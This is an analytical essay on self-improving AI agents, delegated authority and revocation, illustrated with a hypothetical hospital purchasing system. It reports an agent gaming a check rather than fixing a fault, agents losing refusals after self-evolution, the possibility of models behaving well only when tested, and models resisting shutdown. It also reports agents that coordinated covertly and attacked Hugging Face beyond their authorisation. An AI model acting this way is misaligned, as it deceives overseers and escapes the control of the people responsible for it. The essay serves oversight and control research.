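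1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, starting with ten. Stronger agents get more tasks.
5. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

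The language model inside the agents never changes, so all the improvement comes from the code around it. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains were smaller when the original agent made all the changes, and also when each agent could build only on the latest version. The improvements carried over to a language model not used during the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

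Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolation, kept a record of every change, and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. They reported that in a separate trial, one version scored well by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault. They warned that if the tests leave out safety, the system could drift further from what people want with each generation.

The machine improved a great deal without proofs, which is awkward for the proof view. But its scores measure only programming, so they don't show whether the last agent would accept an order to stop as readily as the first. Similarly, if a purchasing system judged its rewrites by cost and delivery times, the board wouldn't know whether those rewrites had changed its vetting.

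The design follows the fixed-limit view in one respect, because the agents cannot edit the program that selects parents and maintains the archive. Other systems lack this protection. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names hyperagents and Gödel Agent as systems that can edit their own self-modification procedure. Sceptics about amendment rules would expect trouble with such systems, since a system that can rewrite its own test can make the test easier.

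### Safety loss in agents that learn from experience

An agent can lose a disposition that nobody tried to change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared agents before and after they had improved themselves on ordinary tasks. In one experiment, an agent spent three rounds repairing software and saved summaries of the strategies that had worked. In another, a program searched for the best workflow, or sequence of steps, for an agent to follow. The researchers then asked both agents for harmful code, and finally tried to restore the lost disposition by adding a reminder to the agents' instructions.

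| Change | Measure | Before | After | After the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Added memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow made three separate attempts at each task and chose the best one. For a harmful request, the choosing step tended to select the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous. A board member who read the workflow would probably have approved it because it looked harmless.

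The speed of the loss varied. When models trained on tasks they had set themselves, their safety scores fell gradually. In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then suddenly got worse by round 60. Between those rounds, it received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. A purchasing system praised for one fast order from an unvetted supplier might similarly come to treat such orders as the way to earn praise, and a check made the month before would not have predicted the change.

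Later studies also found that safety declined. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), models from three families initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of training themselves, they refused about 70–75%, with much of the drop in the first 200 steps. In *SEABench* (2026), self-improving agents completed 47.2% of 720 tasks, compared with 35.7% for unchanged agents. But they also failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), compared with 833 (24%) for the unchanged agents. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that even harmless stored experience can turn a safe response into an unsafe one, because the stored examples are all about taking action.

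These results are evidence against assuming that a successor keeps its predecessor's good habits by default. They are weaker evidence about corrigibility, because an agent could stop refusing harmful requests and still accept correction. These agents also lacked a safeguard like Nayebi's, which gives each new agent a fixed set of values. But in the memory experiment, the agent's behaviour changed when it read its own notes, even though its underlying model stayed exactly the same. Copying values into a successor might therefore not be enough if the successor also inherits a memory that weakens them.

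The fixed-limit view has its own problem with tools. Shao and colleagues gave 25 pairs of tasks to agents built on eight models. The first task in each pair was harmless and might lead the agent to write a tool. The second was similar but called for more care. On average, the agents acted unsafely on the second task 65.5% of the time, either because the new tool had a security flaw or because they used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The agents were also poor at judging other people's software. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in public projects, the best of six models refused to turn those projects into tools only 7.3% of the time. An instruction to consider safety raised that to 69.0%.

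Tools like these could mislead a monitor in the same way as the reporting tool that also sent its reports to a supplier. The payment program would still enforce the spending limit, but a monitor that relied on a tool's description would miss whatever the description left out.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If a successor learns from its predecessor's output, the board could read that output first. Experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that reading it might not reveal everything the successor will learn. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends their work. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and train a "student" copy of the same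 model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats much more often than it did before training.

*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) summarises a theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved. If a teacher and a student began with the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, on average, whatever the output contains. The theorem covers only a single step, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will become noticeable after full training.

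In practice, the effect often fails:

- *Different models.* According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the teacher and student must share a base model. Nief and colleagues also found no effect with Llama 3.1, even though teacher and student matched.
- *Different training.* Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights alone and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with add-ons of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.
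- *Different instructions.* A student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50.4% of answers when its opening instructions matched those used in training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%.
- *Missing clues.* The trait passes mainly through the few places where the teacher's traits change which number it writes. Ignoring those places during training mostly removes the effect.

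Subliminal learning may be less fragile than Nief and colleagues conclude. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and outsiders can't check how OpenAI trains those. The amount of data also matters. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) ignored only the first revealing place in each example. With 60,000 examples, this reduced the measured transfer from 8.5 to 7.1, still far above the 2.0 that 10,000 examples produced with nothing ignored.

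Ordinary sentences can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased statements, including one that called dolphins vicious bullies. Several checks confirmed that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, but a student trained on them still came to favour dolphins. The student's trait may also differ slightly from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes picked up a related trait, such as a preference for a different colour, more strongly than the teacher's own.

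If the purchasing system trained its successors on its own past orders, it would easily meet the first condition, because they would probably share its base model. On the proof view, a proof about the training data would then not be enough, and the system would need to establish something about the successor itself. This kind of training can replace one colour with another, so it is a poor way to copy a precise commitment, though corrigibility theorists might hope that it also passes on good dispositions. The fixed-limit view is least affected, because the payment program compares the same two numbers whatever the successor has absorbed.

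Retraining each successor from a different base model would reduce the risk but somewhat lower performance. It would not affect traits passed on openly, such as through a note in memory recommending an unvetted supplier.

### A gate for self-made changes

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) tested whether a gate could admit a system's good changes to itself and stop bad ones. The system works for a simulated lender, screening customers and their owners for legal risks. In each case, an automatic check raises a flag or clears the customer. The regulator then changes its interpretation of the rules, for example by raising the ownership share that requires a flag. The old check now raises too many flags, so the system must repair itself.

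Akhtyamov lets the system change only its "harness", meaning its instructions, the way it uses tools and the checks it combines. The language model's weights would stay fixed, so that each change is a readable edit with a cause and a test result. Before a change takes effect, the gate tries it on past cases and requires two things:

1. The change must significantly reduce the kind of error that prompted it.
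2. It may spoil no more than 0.5% of the cases that the present version gets right.

The comparison system had a weaker check. It accepted any change that produced fewer visible errors in recent cases. Each ran 90 times.

| | With the gate | With the weaker check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Harmful changes admitted | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with over 10% of flags missed | 0 | 49 |

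The weaker check failed because analysts in the simulation review every flag but only 5% of cleared cases. Raising fewer flags therefore makes the errors they see disappear, even as the system lets risky customers through. In one group of ten runs, the system ended up missing an average of 79.7% of the flags it should have raised.

In one run with the gate, the system proposed to stop treating official sanctions-style designations as a reason to flag a case. The change removed 287 false alarms among past cases, so it passed the first requirement. But it also got 864 of the 6,696 cases wrong that the old version had got right (about 13%), so the gate rejected it. A purchasing system could make a similar mistake by dropping its supplier checks, if the hospital noticed every delay but few of the bad suppliers that got through.

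A person had to set the gate's standard. Akhtyamov relabelled the past cases under the new rule, and in a real company the compliance staff would have to write that rule down. When the gate used the old labels, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct repair 470 times. The gate was also too strict in the hardest setting, where it rejected the correct repair 24 times and the system recovered in only five of ten runs. Raising the limit on spoiled cases from 0.5% to 1% fixed this without admitting any harmful changes.

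The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Akhtyamov looked for harmful changes in one half of the past cases after the gate had used the other half, and the two halves were so alike that a change that passed on one would nearly always pass on the other. The experiment also used a simple program, not a language model, to pick changes from a fixed list that included the right answer. A language model that could write any instruction might find changes that pass the gate for the wrong reasons.

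Still, the contrast between the two checks supports the statistical branch of the proof view, and suggests that the choice of cases matters as much as the statistics. The gate judged each change separately, so a hospital that tested thousands of changes might want to add an error budget. Akhtyamov's result also supports the fixed-limit view's advice to keep the test where the system cannot edit it. It offers less support to corrigibility theorists, because the gate measured flags and not whether the system would accept correction. The role of the compliance staff is most relevant to the view that controllers are in charge only on paper. In a real company, the staff would write one rule and the gate would apply it to thousands of proposals, which might give them more real authority than reading the proposals one by one. The simulation involved no staff, so it did not test this.

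### What an inspector can see

The gate works on the parts of a system that people can read, but many agents also change in other ways. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a long-running agent into five layers.

| Layer | What it might be at the hospital | What an inspector can do |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | The model's general knowledge and skill | Observe behaviour |
| Safety training | Its habit of refusing harmful requests | Observe behaviour |
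| Self-description | A file that tells it to be careful and use vetted suppliers | Read it, compare versions, undo changes |
| Memory | Its notes on past orders | Read the notes, but not see how much they matter |
| Changed weights | What it has learned by training itself | Test behaviour and keep old copies |

Tallam argues that the layers that matter most are the hardest to inspect, and gives a formula for how difficult each one is to govern:

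difficulty = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) / (observability + 0.05)

Each quantity is a number between 0 and 1, and the 0.05 prevents division by zero. With Tallam's values, the self-description scores 0.02, because people can easily read it and undo changes to it. Memory scores 0.61 and changed weights 0.90. The values are illustrations, not measurements, so the ranking depends on Tallam's judgement.

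A small experiment tests part of the argument. Tallam gave an agent a self-description that told it to be careful, then replaced it with one that told it to be decisive. Users then repeatedly asked for fast answers with few warnings, and the agent saved some of these requests. Finally, Tallam restored the careful description but left the memory in place. Another model rated how decisive the agent's answers were on five difficult questions, such as whether to approve a suspicious payment. The careful agent scored 2.0 out of 7, the decisive one with memory scored 7.0, and the restored one scored 5.4. The share of the change that remained was:

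(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

An inspector who read only the self-description would have concluded that the agent was careful again. The cause of the change is less clear, because Tallam did not test an agent that kept the careful description throughout and received the same user requests. Such an agent might have become just as decisive, which would mean that the change came from following users' wishes and that the edited description had no lasting effect of its own. The experiment also used only five questions and one family of models.

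Either explanation is a problem for a board that approves changes by reading them. The board would see an amendment to the charter or an edit to the instructions, but not the combined effect of several hundred notes. Corrigibility theorists would have to test whether a system still accepts correction after months of work, not only when it starts. Proponents of the fixed-limit view can accept an unreadable memory as long as the limit covers every effect that matters, but they would have to treat a new note as a possible change to the system.

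### When the models do the measuring

People can't test everything themselves, so they have begun to delegate some of the measuring too. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings behind this estimate.

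A constant bias in the ratings could not easily explain a rise that large, because if the models tended to give AI too much credit, the February figure would have been too high as well. But the raters could share blind spots with the systems they rated, as copies of the purchasing system would if the hospital used them to review its orders. Outside researchers could check this by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

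The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's bottleneck has become people's capacity to review the code Claude produces. This fits the argument that delegation can leave a controller only nominally in charge, but it doesn't prove it, because the bottleneck could also mean that the company still insists on careful review. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how often reviewers find serious faults and what happens when they do.

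Both figures indicate how much work an evaluator would have to understand, which matters for every view that relies on people to judge a successor. They don't measure dispositions. A model that leads a quarter of a company's research could be more willing to stop than one that leads very little.

### An experiment over many generations

Most of these experiments compare a system before and after a fairly short period of change, and the same researchers often designed both the system and the test. A longer experiment could follow one purchasing agent in a simulated hospital through 50 generations, with outside evaluators checking each version. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains why the length matters. If each generation lost 1% of its remaining safety, nobody might notice a single step, but about 40% would be gone after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). This steady loss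 is hypothetical, and the models that trained themselves for 500 steps levelled off instead. A 50-generation experiment would help show which pattern is more common.

The experiment would need six groups of, say, 20 family lines each. One group, for comparison, would keep any rewrite that improved its purchasing score. Each of the other five would add a safeguard or condition to test one of the views.

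| What the group adds | View | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| The system may also amend the test for its rewrites | No power to amend can stay fixed | The test is as strict at the end as at the start |
| A statistical test with an error budget checks the commitments | Proof | Versions pass but have lost commitments |
| An outside program copies corrigible values into every version | Accepting correction | Later versions resist orders to stop |
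| A monitor enforces a ceiling on effects | Fixed limit | Harmful effects get past the monitor |
| A board approves each version from the system's own reports | Control only on paper | The board rejects faulty versions as reliably as the evaluators do |

The evaluators should write their own tests, keep them secret and change them between generations. They should not know which group or generation a version comes from, and any models they use should be built on a different base model from the agents'. They should record what each version tried to do as well as what it achieved. If attempts to overspend rose for 50 generations while the ceiling kept actual overspending at zero, the agents' dispositions would have got worse, but testing effects alone would miss the change.

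The experiment would need many tests to detect rare failures. To be 95% confident that a version fails less than once in 1,000 tests, the evaluators would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. Checking 120 family lines at four points would take 1.44 million tests, so programs would have to score most of them, and people could recheck only a sample. The results would apply only to designs like those in the experiment, since no program can check every possible system for corrigibility.

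The experimenters should also plant some faults, such as a version that ignores every hundredth order to stop, without telling the evaluators where. If the evaluators found only half of these faults, finding none in the other versions would be weak evidence that those versions had none. A version might also recognise a test and behave well until it ended. The evaluators could look for this by mixing tests into the simulated hospital's ordinary work and comparing each version's behaviour when the signs of a test were obvious with its behaviour when there were none.

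## Can authority be taken back once it has spread?

Suppose an evaluator finds that the purchasing system's new version ignores some orders to stop. The board votes to end the system's authority, but the system has already appointed helpers, and those helpers have appointed others. If the board can recall all this authority, it can repair its mistake. Otherwise, each delegation may be a permanent loss, and the board has to get every one right in advance.

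The five views depend on recall to different degrees. The proof view depends on it least, because the agent checks a successor before creating it, though an error budget still allows an occasional bad rewrite. A ceiling limits the damage if recall fails. Corrigibility theorists need recall to work on every successor, since accepting recall is part of what they mean by corrigible. Those who think controllers are in charge only on paper doubt that the board could manage without the system after recalling the system's authority. Sceptics about amendment rules would add that the board might give away its power of recall.

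The board has the final say in the examples below, as it does under the board charter. Under the solo charter, the purchasing system would decide whether to recall its own helpers, and the hospital could stop them only from outside the charter, for instance through its bank.

### What a recall has to do

Taking authority back from a tree of delegates involves four tasks:

- *Stop new actions.* The payment program must refuse any order that the purchasing system places after the board's vote.
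- *Reach delegates of delegates.* The delivery company's agent must lose its permission too, even if nobody at the hospital knows the agent exists.
- *Deal with work under way.* A supplier may already have an order that it will ship on Friday. Somebody has to cancel the order or accept it and record the cost.
- *Prevent the reuse of old permissions.* A helper that was offline during the recall might return a week later with a permission that still looks valid. So might a restored copy of old software.

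Zhu and Wang's ledger handles the first, second and fourth tasks for every order that passes through it, because it checks each action against a permanent list of cuts. Recall is harder when somebody accepts a permission without asking the hospital, as a supplier's website might if it accepts any order with a valid digital signature.

The agents' own memories are a poor substitute for a ledger. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and Lee, 2026) tested whether language models could keep track of grants and withdrawals. When one withdrawal also ended the grants that depended on it, the model Qwen3.6 passed 19 of 32 paired tests using the memory it had kept, and 30 using the full history. For expired permissions, it passed 14 using its memory and 31 using the full history. Another model, Gemma 4, did about equally well either way in one set of tests (28 and 27), so the weakness may not be general. But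 a helper that relies on its notes could unknowingly keep buying after a recall.

### Delegates with more than one superior

It is also difficult to recall only the intended authority. Suppose the ward buyer and the surgery buyer both appoint the same delivery planner, and the ward buyer then withdraws its appointment. The planner should keep working, because it still has authority from the surgery buyer.

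Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define exactly who should lose authority when one appointment ends. They treat the grants as a network, G, in which an agent has authority if at least one unbroken line of grants connects it to the original source. If e is the appointment that ends, then:

agents that lose authority = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of all agents with such a line. An agent therefore loses its authority only if every line to it passes through e. If the board ends the purchasing system's own authority, the planner has to stop, because both of its lines pass through that system.

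Two common shortcuts give the wrong answer. Cutting off everyone below the withdrawn appointment would stop the planner while the surgery buyer still needed it. Cutting off only the agents on the hospital's own records would miss the delivery company's agent. A third error occurs when both buyers withdraw their appointments at the same moment. If the software checks each withdrawal separately, it counts the planner's other appointment as still valid and revokes nothing.

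Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a program for coordinating agents. In 13 of them, some agent had more than one superior, and 8 involved agents shared between organisations. Over 20 repetitions of each, their method preserved all 320 shared agents that the first shortcut would have cut off. The method assumes that any one superior's permission is enough, so it would need a different formula for a delegate that requires two approvals. It also determines only who should lose authority, and relies on other software to send the notifications.

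### How long a recall can take

Some designs let permissions expire, so that no one has to be notified of a revocation. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for identifying agents and tracing their permissions, recommends permissions that last less than an hour over a separate revocation system. How long it takes to withdraw authority then depends on who renews the permissions.

Suppose the purchasing system appoints five helpers, each helper appoints five more, and so on for four levels. That makes 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 delegates. Each permission lasts ten minutes, and each delegate renews its permission through its immediate superior. At noon, the board ends the purchasing system's authority.

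The system can no longer renew anyone's permission, but a first-level helper that renewed its permission just before noon can work until almost 12:10. Just before then, it can give its own helpers another ten minutes, and they can do the same for theirs.

| Level | Delegates | Last permission ends if each renews from its superior | Last permission ends if all renew from the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
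| 1 | 5 | 12:10 | 12:10 |
| 2 | 25 | 12:20 | 12:10 |
| 3 | 125 | 12:30 | 12:10 |
| 4 | 625 | 12:40 | 12:10 |

The longest delay is the number of levels multiplied by the life of a permission, here 4 × 10 = 40 minutes. The bottom level, which has 80% of the delegates, stops last. If all 780 delegates renewed their permissions directly with the hospital, the delay would be at most ten minutes, and the hospital's server would have to handle only 1.3 requests a second. But if the server failed for ten minutes, every delegate would stop, including the ones that order saline.

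*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for networks of agents, would shorten the delay without this dependence by requiring that a delegate's permission end no later than its superior's. A first-level helper whose permission ends at 12:10 could then renew its own delegates only until 12:10, so all four levels would stop by that time. This would require more frequent renewal, because a superior with one minute left can pass on only one minute. Limiting the depth of the tree also helps. *AIP* allows three levels of delegation by default, which would reduce the example to 155 delegates and 30 minutes.

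Permissions can also depend on a signal that the superior is still in charge. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, calls delegates that keep acting after their superior has stopped "zombie agents". In Deochake's design, each superior regularly sends out a signed signal, and its delegates must show a recent one whenever they use their permissions. When the signals stop, the permissions fail within a fixed time:

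delay ≤ W + Δ + ε

W is the greatest age at which a signal still counts, Δ is the interval between signals, and ε allows for differences between clocks. With a signal every ten seconds, Deochake puts the longest delay at 40 seconds, compared with an hour for a common kind of access token. In a test, all 49 agents, spread over four levels, lost access within the predicted limit.

This design also has drawbacks. A network failure that blocks the signals stops honest delegates just as a recall would. An attacker who steals a superior's signing key can keep producing signals, so the hospital must tell everyone to reject that key. The test results come from Deochake, who works for the security company SentinelOne.

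Software may still do a lot in forty seconds. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, points out that the number of unauthorised actions after a recall can reach the agent's speed multiplied by the life of its permission. In a simulation where an agent made 100 requests per time step, a permission that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 requests after its recall. Sending out the recall immediately still allowed 500, because the message took five steps to arrive. A permission limited to 50 requests, after which the agent had to ask the issuer for another, allowed only 50, however fast the agent worked.

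Suppose each delegate at the hospital can place one order a minute. In the worst case, the 780 delegates place 29,300 orders after noon if they renew their permissions with their superiors, and 7,800 if they renew them with the hospital. If they must return to the hospital after every three orders, they place at most 2,340. The limit applies to each permission separately, so the total grows with the number of delegates. Each permission also needs an expiry date, or a delegate with one order left could place it next year. Parakhin, who works for Okta, which sells identity software, tested these limits only in simulation.

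### A definition of complete recall

Ending a permission does not stop an order that someone has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, revokes its credential and sees the program exit. The controller is correct that all three have happened, but the task's authority is still in use, because a queue at another company has already accepted a message from the task and a worker there can still act on it.

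Their definition of complete recall concerns one original grant and one "cut", the moment when the central ledger ends that grant. It also refers to gates, the programs that make the last decision on whether an action takes effect. The hospital's payment program is a gate, and so is the part of a supplier's system that confirms orders. The recall is complete when:

1. Every gate has learned of the cut and put up a barrier against the old grant.
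2. No gate accepts an action under the old grant after its barrier goes up.
3. Every action still open at the cut, or accepted between the cut and the barrier, has an exact receipt and cannot lead to further actions.
4. Every task, credential, timer or other carrier of the old authority has ended, is covered by such receipts, or has moved to an independent grant.
5. Every message in transit at the cut has a recorded outcome.

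For an action that a gate accepted under the old grant, the order of events must be:

action accepted → barrier → receipt

Each gate records this order in its own log, so the hospital and its suppliers do not need to agree on the exact time.

Complete recall in this sense doesn't mean that all activity has stopped, and it doesn't undo earlier actions. If a supplier accepted an order one minute before its barrier went up, the hospital may still have to pay.

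### How the protocol works

Zhu and Wang's protocol has six steps, which would work as follows at the hospital:

1. *Cut.* The ledger permanently ends the purchasing system's grant. It also fixes the list of gates and companies to check and the list of messages in transit. Nobody can create or enlarge a permission under the old grant from then on.
2. *Find what depends on it.* Each task has a record of the grant it is using. The ledger marks every task that uses the old one.
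3. *Put up barriers.* Each gate starts refusing actions under the old grant.
4. *Account for transfers.* Every message has its own number and must end in exactly one way: accepted by a known task, refused or expired.
5. *Report.* Each company signs a statement of what it has closed, what it accepted before its barrier and what it cannot determine.
6. *Combine the reports.* The result is "complete", "not complete" or "cannot tell". Waiting longer never turns either of the last two into the first.

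The fourth step prevents a mistake that honest reports could cause. For example, a supplier might report that it has no unfinished orders because it has just sent its last one to the delivery company. The delivery company might also report having none because that order hasn't reached it yet. Both reports would be true even though an order was still on its way.

The second and fourth parts of the definition also protect shared workers. Suppose the pharmacy has separately authorised the delivery planner. The planner can continue if it explicitly switches to the pharmacy's grant and does not enlarge its task. Until then, it is still using the purchasing system's authority, and the barriers will stop it. If the planner needed both grants together, losing either would end its authority.

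### What the protocol assumes

Zhu and Wang prove that a certificate of complete recall is never false if nine assumptions hold. They fall into five groups:

- *Grants.* Every new or larger permission comes from the issuer, nobody can forge the records, and the cut is permanent.
- *Coverage.* Every task and message has a complete record of the authority behind it, and the list of gates, companies and channels omits nothing.
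- *Gates.* Each gate enforces its barrier and lists everything relevant that it accepted before.
- *Transfers.* Every message has one number and one outcome, and a switch to another grant happens in a single step.
- *Crashes.* No crash or repeated request can reverse a recorded step.

Two more assumptions are needed only to guarantee that the recall eventually finishes. One is that every company eventually responds. The other is that the amount of unfinished work is finite and every message eventually arrives or expires.

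Coverage is probably the hardest to achieve. If a helper has opened an account with a supplier that isn't on the hospital's list, the certificate does not cover that account. A supplier on the list may also refuse to show its unfinished orders or to put up a barrier. In that case, according to Zhu and Wang, no method can always give the right answer, because the hospital would see the same evidence whether the supplier had no orders left or one delayed order. The protocol then reports "cannot tell".

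### How the protocol performed

Zhu and Wang tested what happens to an action that a worker has already scheduled when somebody tries to stop it.

| Attempt to stop the action | Runs | The late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | 2 | Accepted both times |
| End the grant, with no barrier at the gate | 1 | Accepted |
| End the grant and put up a barrier | 2 | Refused both times |
| The same, after restarting the ledger | 1 | Refused |
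| The same, with a program that had loaded the old records | 1 | Refused |

In the first two runs, the worker acknowledged the cancellation before its action went through. A purchasing system may therefore correctly report that a task is cancelled while an order is still on its way to the supplier.

These seven runs are among 17 cases, all of which ended as Zhu and Wang had specified. The others covered situations such as missing evidence, messages in transit and a switch to an independent grant. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide violations.

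The comparison is good evidence that the barrier caused the difference in results, since the scheduled action was the same in each row. However, the tests used no outside services, and the "actions" were only entries in a record. The tests therefore do not show whether real suppliers, banks and cloud companies would provide the barriers and receipts that the proof requires.

### Recall in law and in practice

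A controller can have the right to take back authority but not the ability. The British Parliament once made laws for Canada, Australia and the other dominions, the self-governing countries of the British Empire. The Statute of Westminster 1931 provided that a later British Act would become part of a dominion's law only if the Act declared that the dominion had requested and consented to it. On Hart's account of continuing power, Parliament could repeal this provision like any other.

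The Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, considered that possibility in *British Coal Corporation v The King* (1935). Canada's parliament had abolished appeals to the Privy Council in criminal cases, and companies with criminal convictions in Quebec asked to appeal anyway. The court upheld the Canadian law. Lord Sankey accepted that the British Parliament could, as a matter of abstract law, repeal or ignore the 1931 provision, but called this "theory" with "no relation to realities".

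Parliament had kept formal authority over Canada but not real authority, because a repeal would have worked only if Canadian judges, officials and police had chosen to apply it. Canada had its own courts, taxes and armed forces, and Parliament could not make it obey by withholding something it needed.

The comparison suggests that whether a delegate can be recalled in practice depends on what it still needs from whoever appointed it. A helper that needs a new permission every ten minutes is easy to recall, but one with its own money, servers and customers may not be, even if its charter allows recall. The 1931 statute was meant to make the dominions independent, but a hospital could lose the power of recall by accident, for example by letting helpers open accounts in their own names.

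Practical recall can also be complete when legal recall is not. The hospital's bank could block every payment within a minute, but the helper's apparent authority might still bind the hospital to a purchase.

### The July 2026 incident

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face looks at first like a failure to control delegates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

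OpenAI had authorised the agents to attempt attacks as part of a test, but nobody had authorised an attack on Hugging Face. An agent that recruited others on the board therefore had no such authority to delegate. The 700 agents were not a tree of delegates, as the hospital's 780 were, and there was no grant to attack Hugging Face that OpenAI could have revoked.

According to OpenAI's account, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. The agents did not defy a recall during the attack. Even a perfect method of revocation would have been useless before the discovery, because a controller has to know that something is wrong before it can order a recall.

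OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement-learning training aimed at deployment. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. After another incident on 20 September, it stopped the training run involved and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. These pauses are evidence that OpenAI could still halt work on its own computers, but they are little evidence of whether authority can be taken back once it has passed to agents run by other companies.

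### Which failures are evidence about delegation

Revocation fails when somebody grants authority, somebody entitled to withdraw it does so, and an agent uses it anyway. The late action that Zhu and Wang's gate accepted after the grant had ended and Deochake's zombie agents are both examples. The two late actions that followed a cancellation are not, because nobody had withdrawn the grant that authorized them. In some experiments, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. This is also relevant to revocation if the models had permission to work until somebody withdrew it.

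The attack on Hugging Face fails the first requirement, because a single agent that had never delegated anything could act without authority in the same way. The attack is evidence about containment, detection and the agents' dispositions. It counts against trusting an agent to respect the limits of its authority, but not against the claim that whoever gives authority can take it back.

Some cases involve both a revoked permission and an action taken without permission. Suppose a hospital revokes a helper's permission to buy gloves, and the helper then buys them with a stolen password. The revocation worked, because the helper could no longer use the old permission and bought the gloves without one. If the hospital counted this as a failure of revocation, it would make its permissions expire sooner when it should be protecting its passwords.

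An experiment could separate the two kinds of failure by giving two groups of agents the same unfinished task. One group would receive a permission that the experimenters later withdrew, and the other would never receive it. If the first group completed the forbidden action more often after the withdrawal, the difference would measure how much authority remained. If both groups completed it equally often, the gate would be failing to stop either group, and delegation would not be the cause. The experimenters should also count attempts, since agents that once held the permission might try harder to get it back.

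Testing recall across a whole tree of delegates would require real services run by several companies. Outsiders could choose the moment of the recall and secretly leave some orders in queues, some helpers offline and some old copies ready to restart. They would record when the last forbidden action happened, how many such actions followed the recall, and how many independently authorised delegates wrongly lost access. If a certificate of complete recall was issued while a hidden order could still go through, an assumption behind the proof would have failed. One supplier should refuse to reveal its unfinished orders, to check that the software reports "cannot tell".

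The hospital would need a different test to show that it can manage without the purchasing system, because software can only confirm that the system has lost its authority. The board could recall all delegated authority without warning and have its staff buy all supplies for a month. The board's power of recall would be real if the wards stayed stocked, but not if it had to restore the system after three days to keep patients safe. In that case, revoking the authority faster would not have helped.
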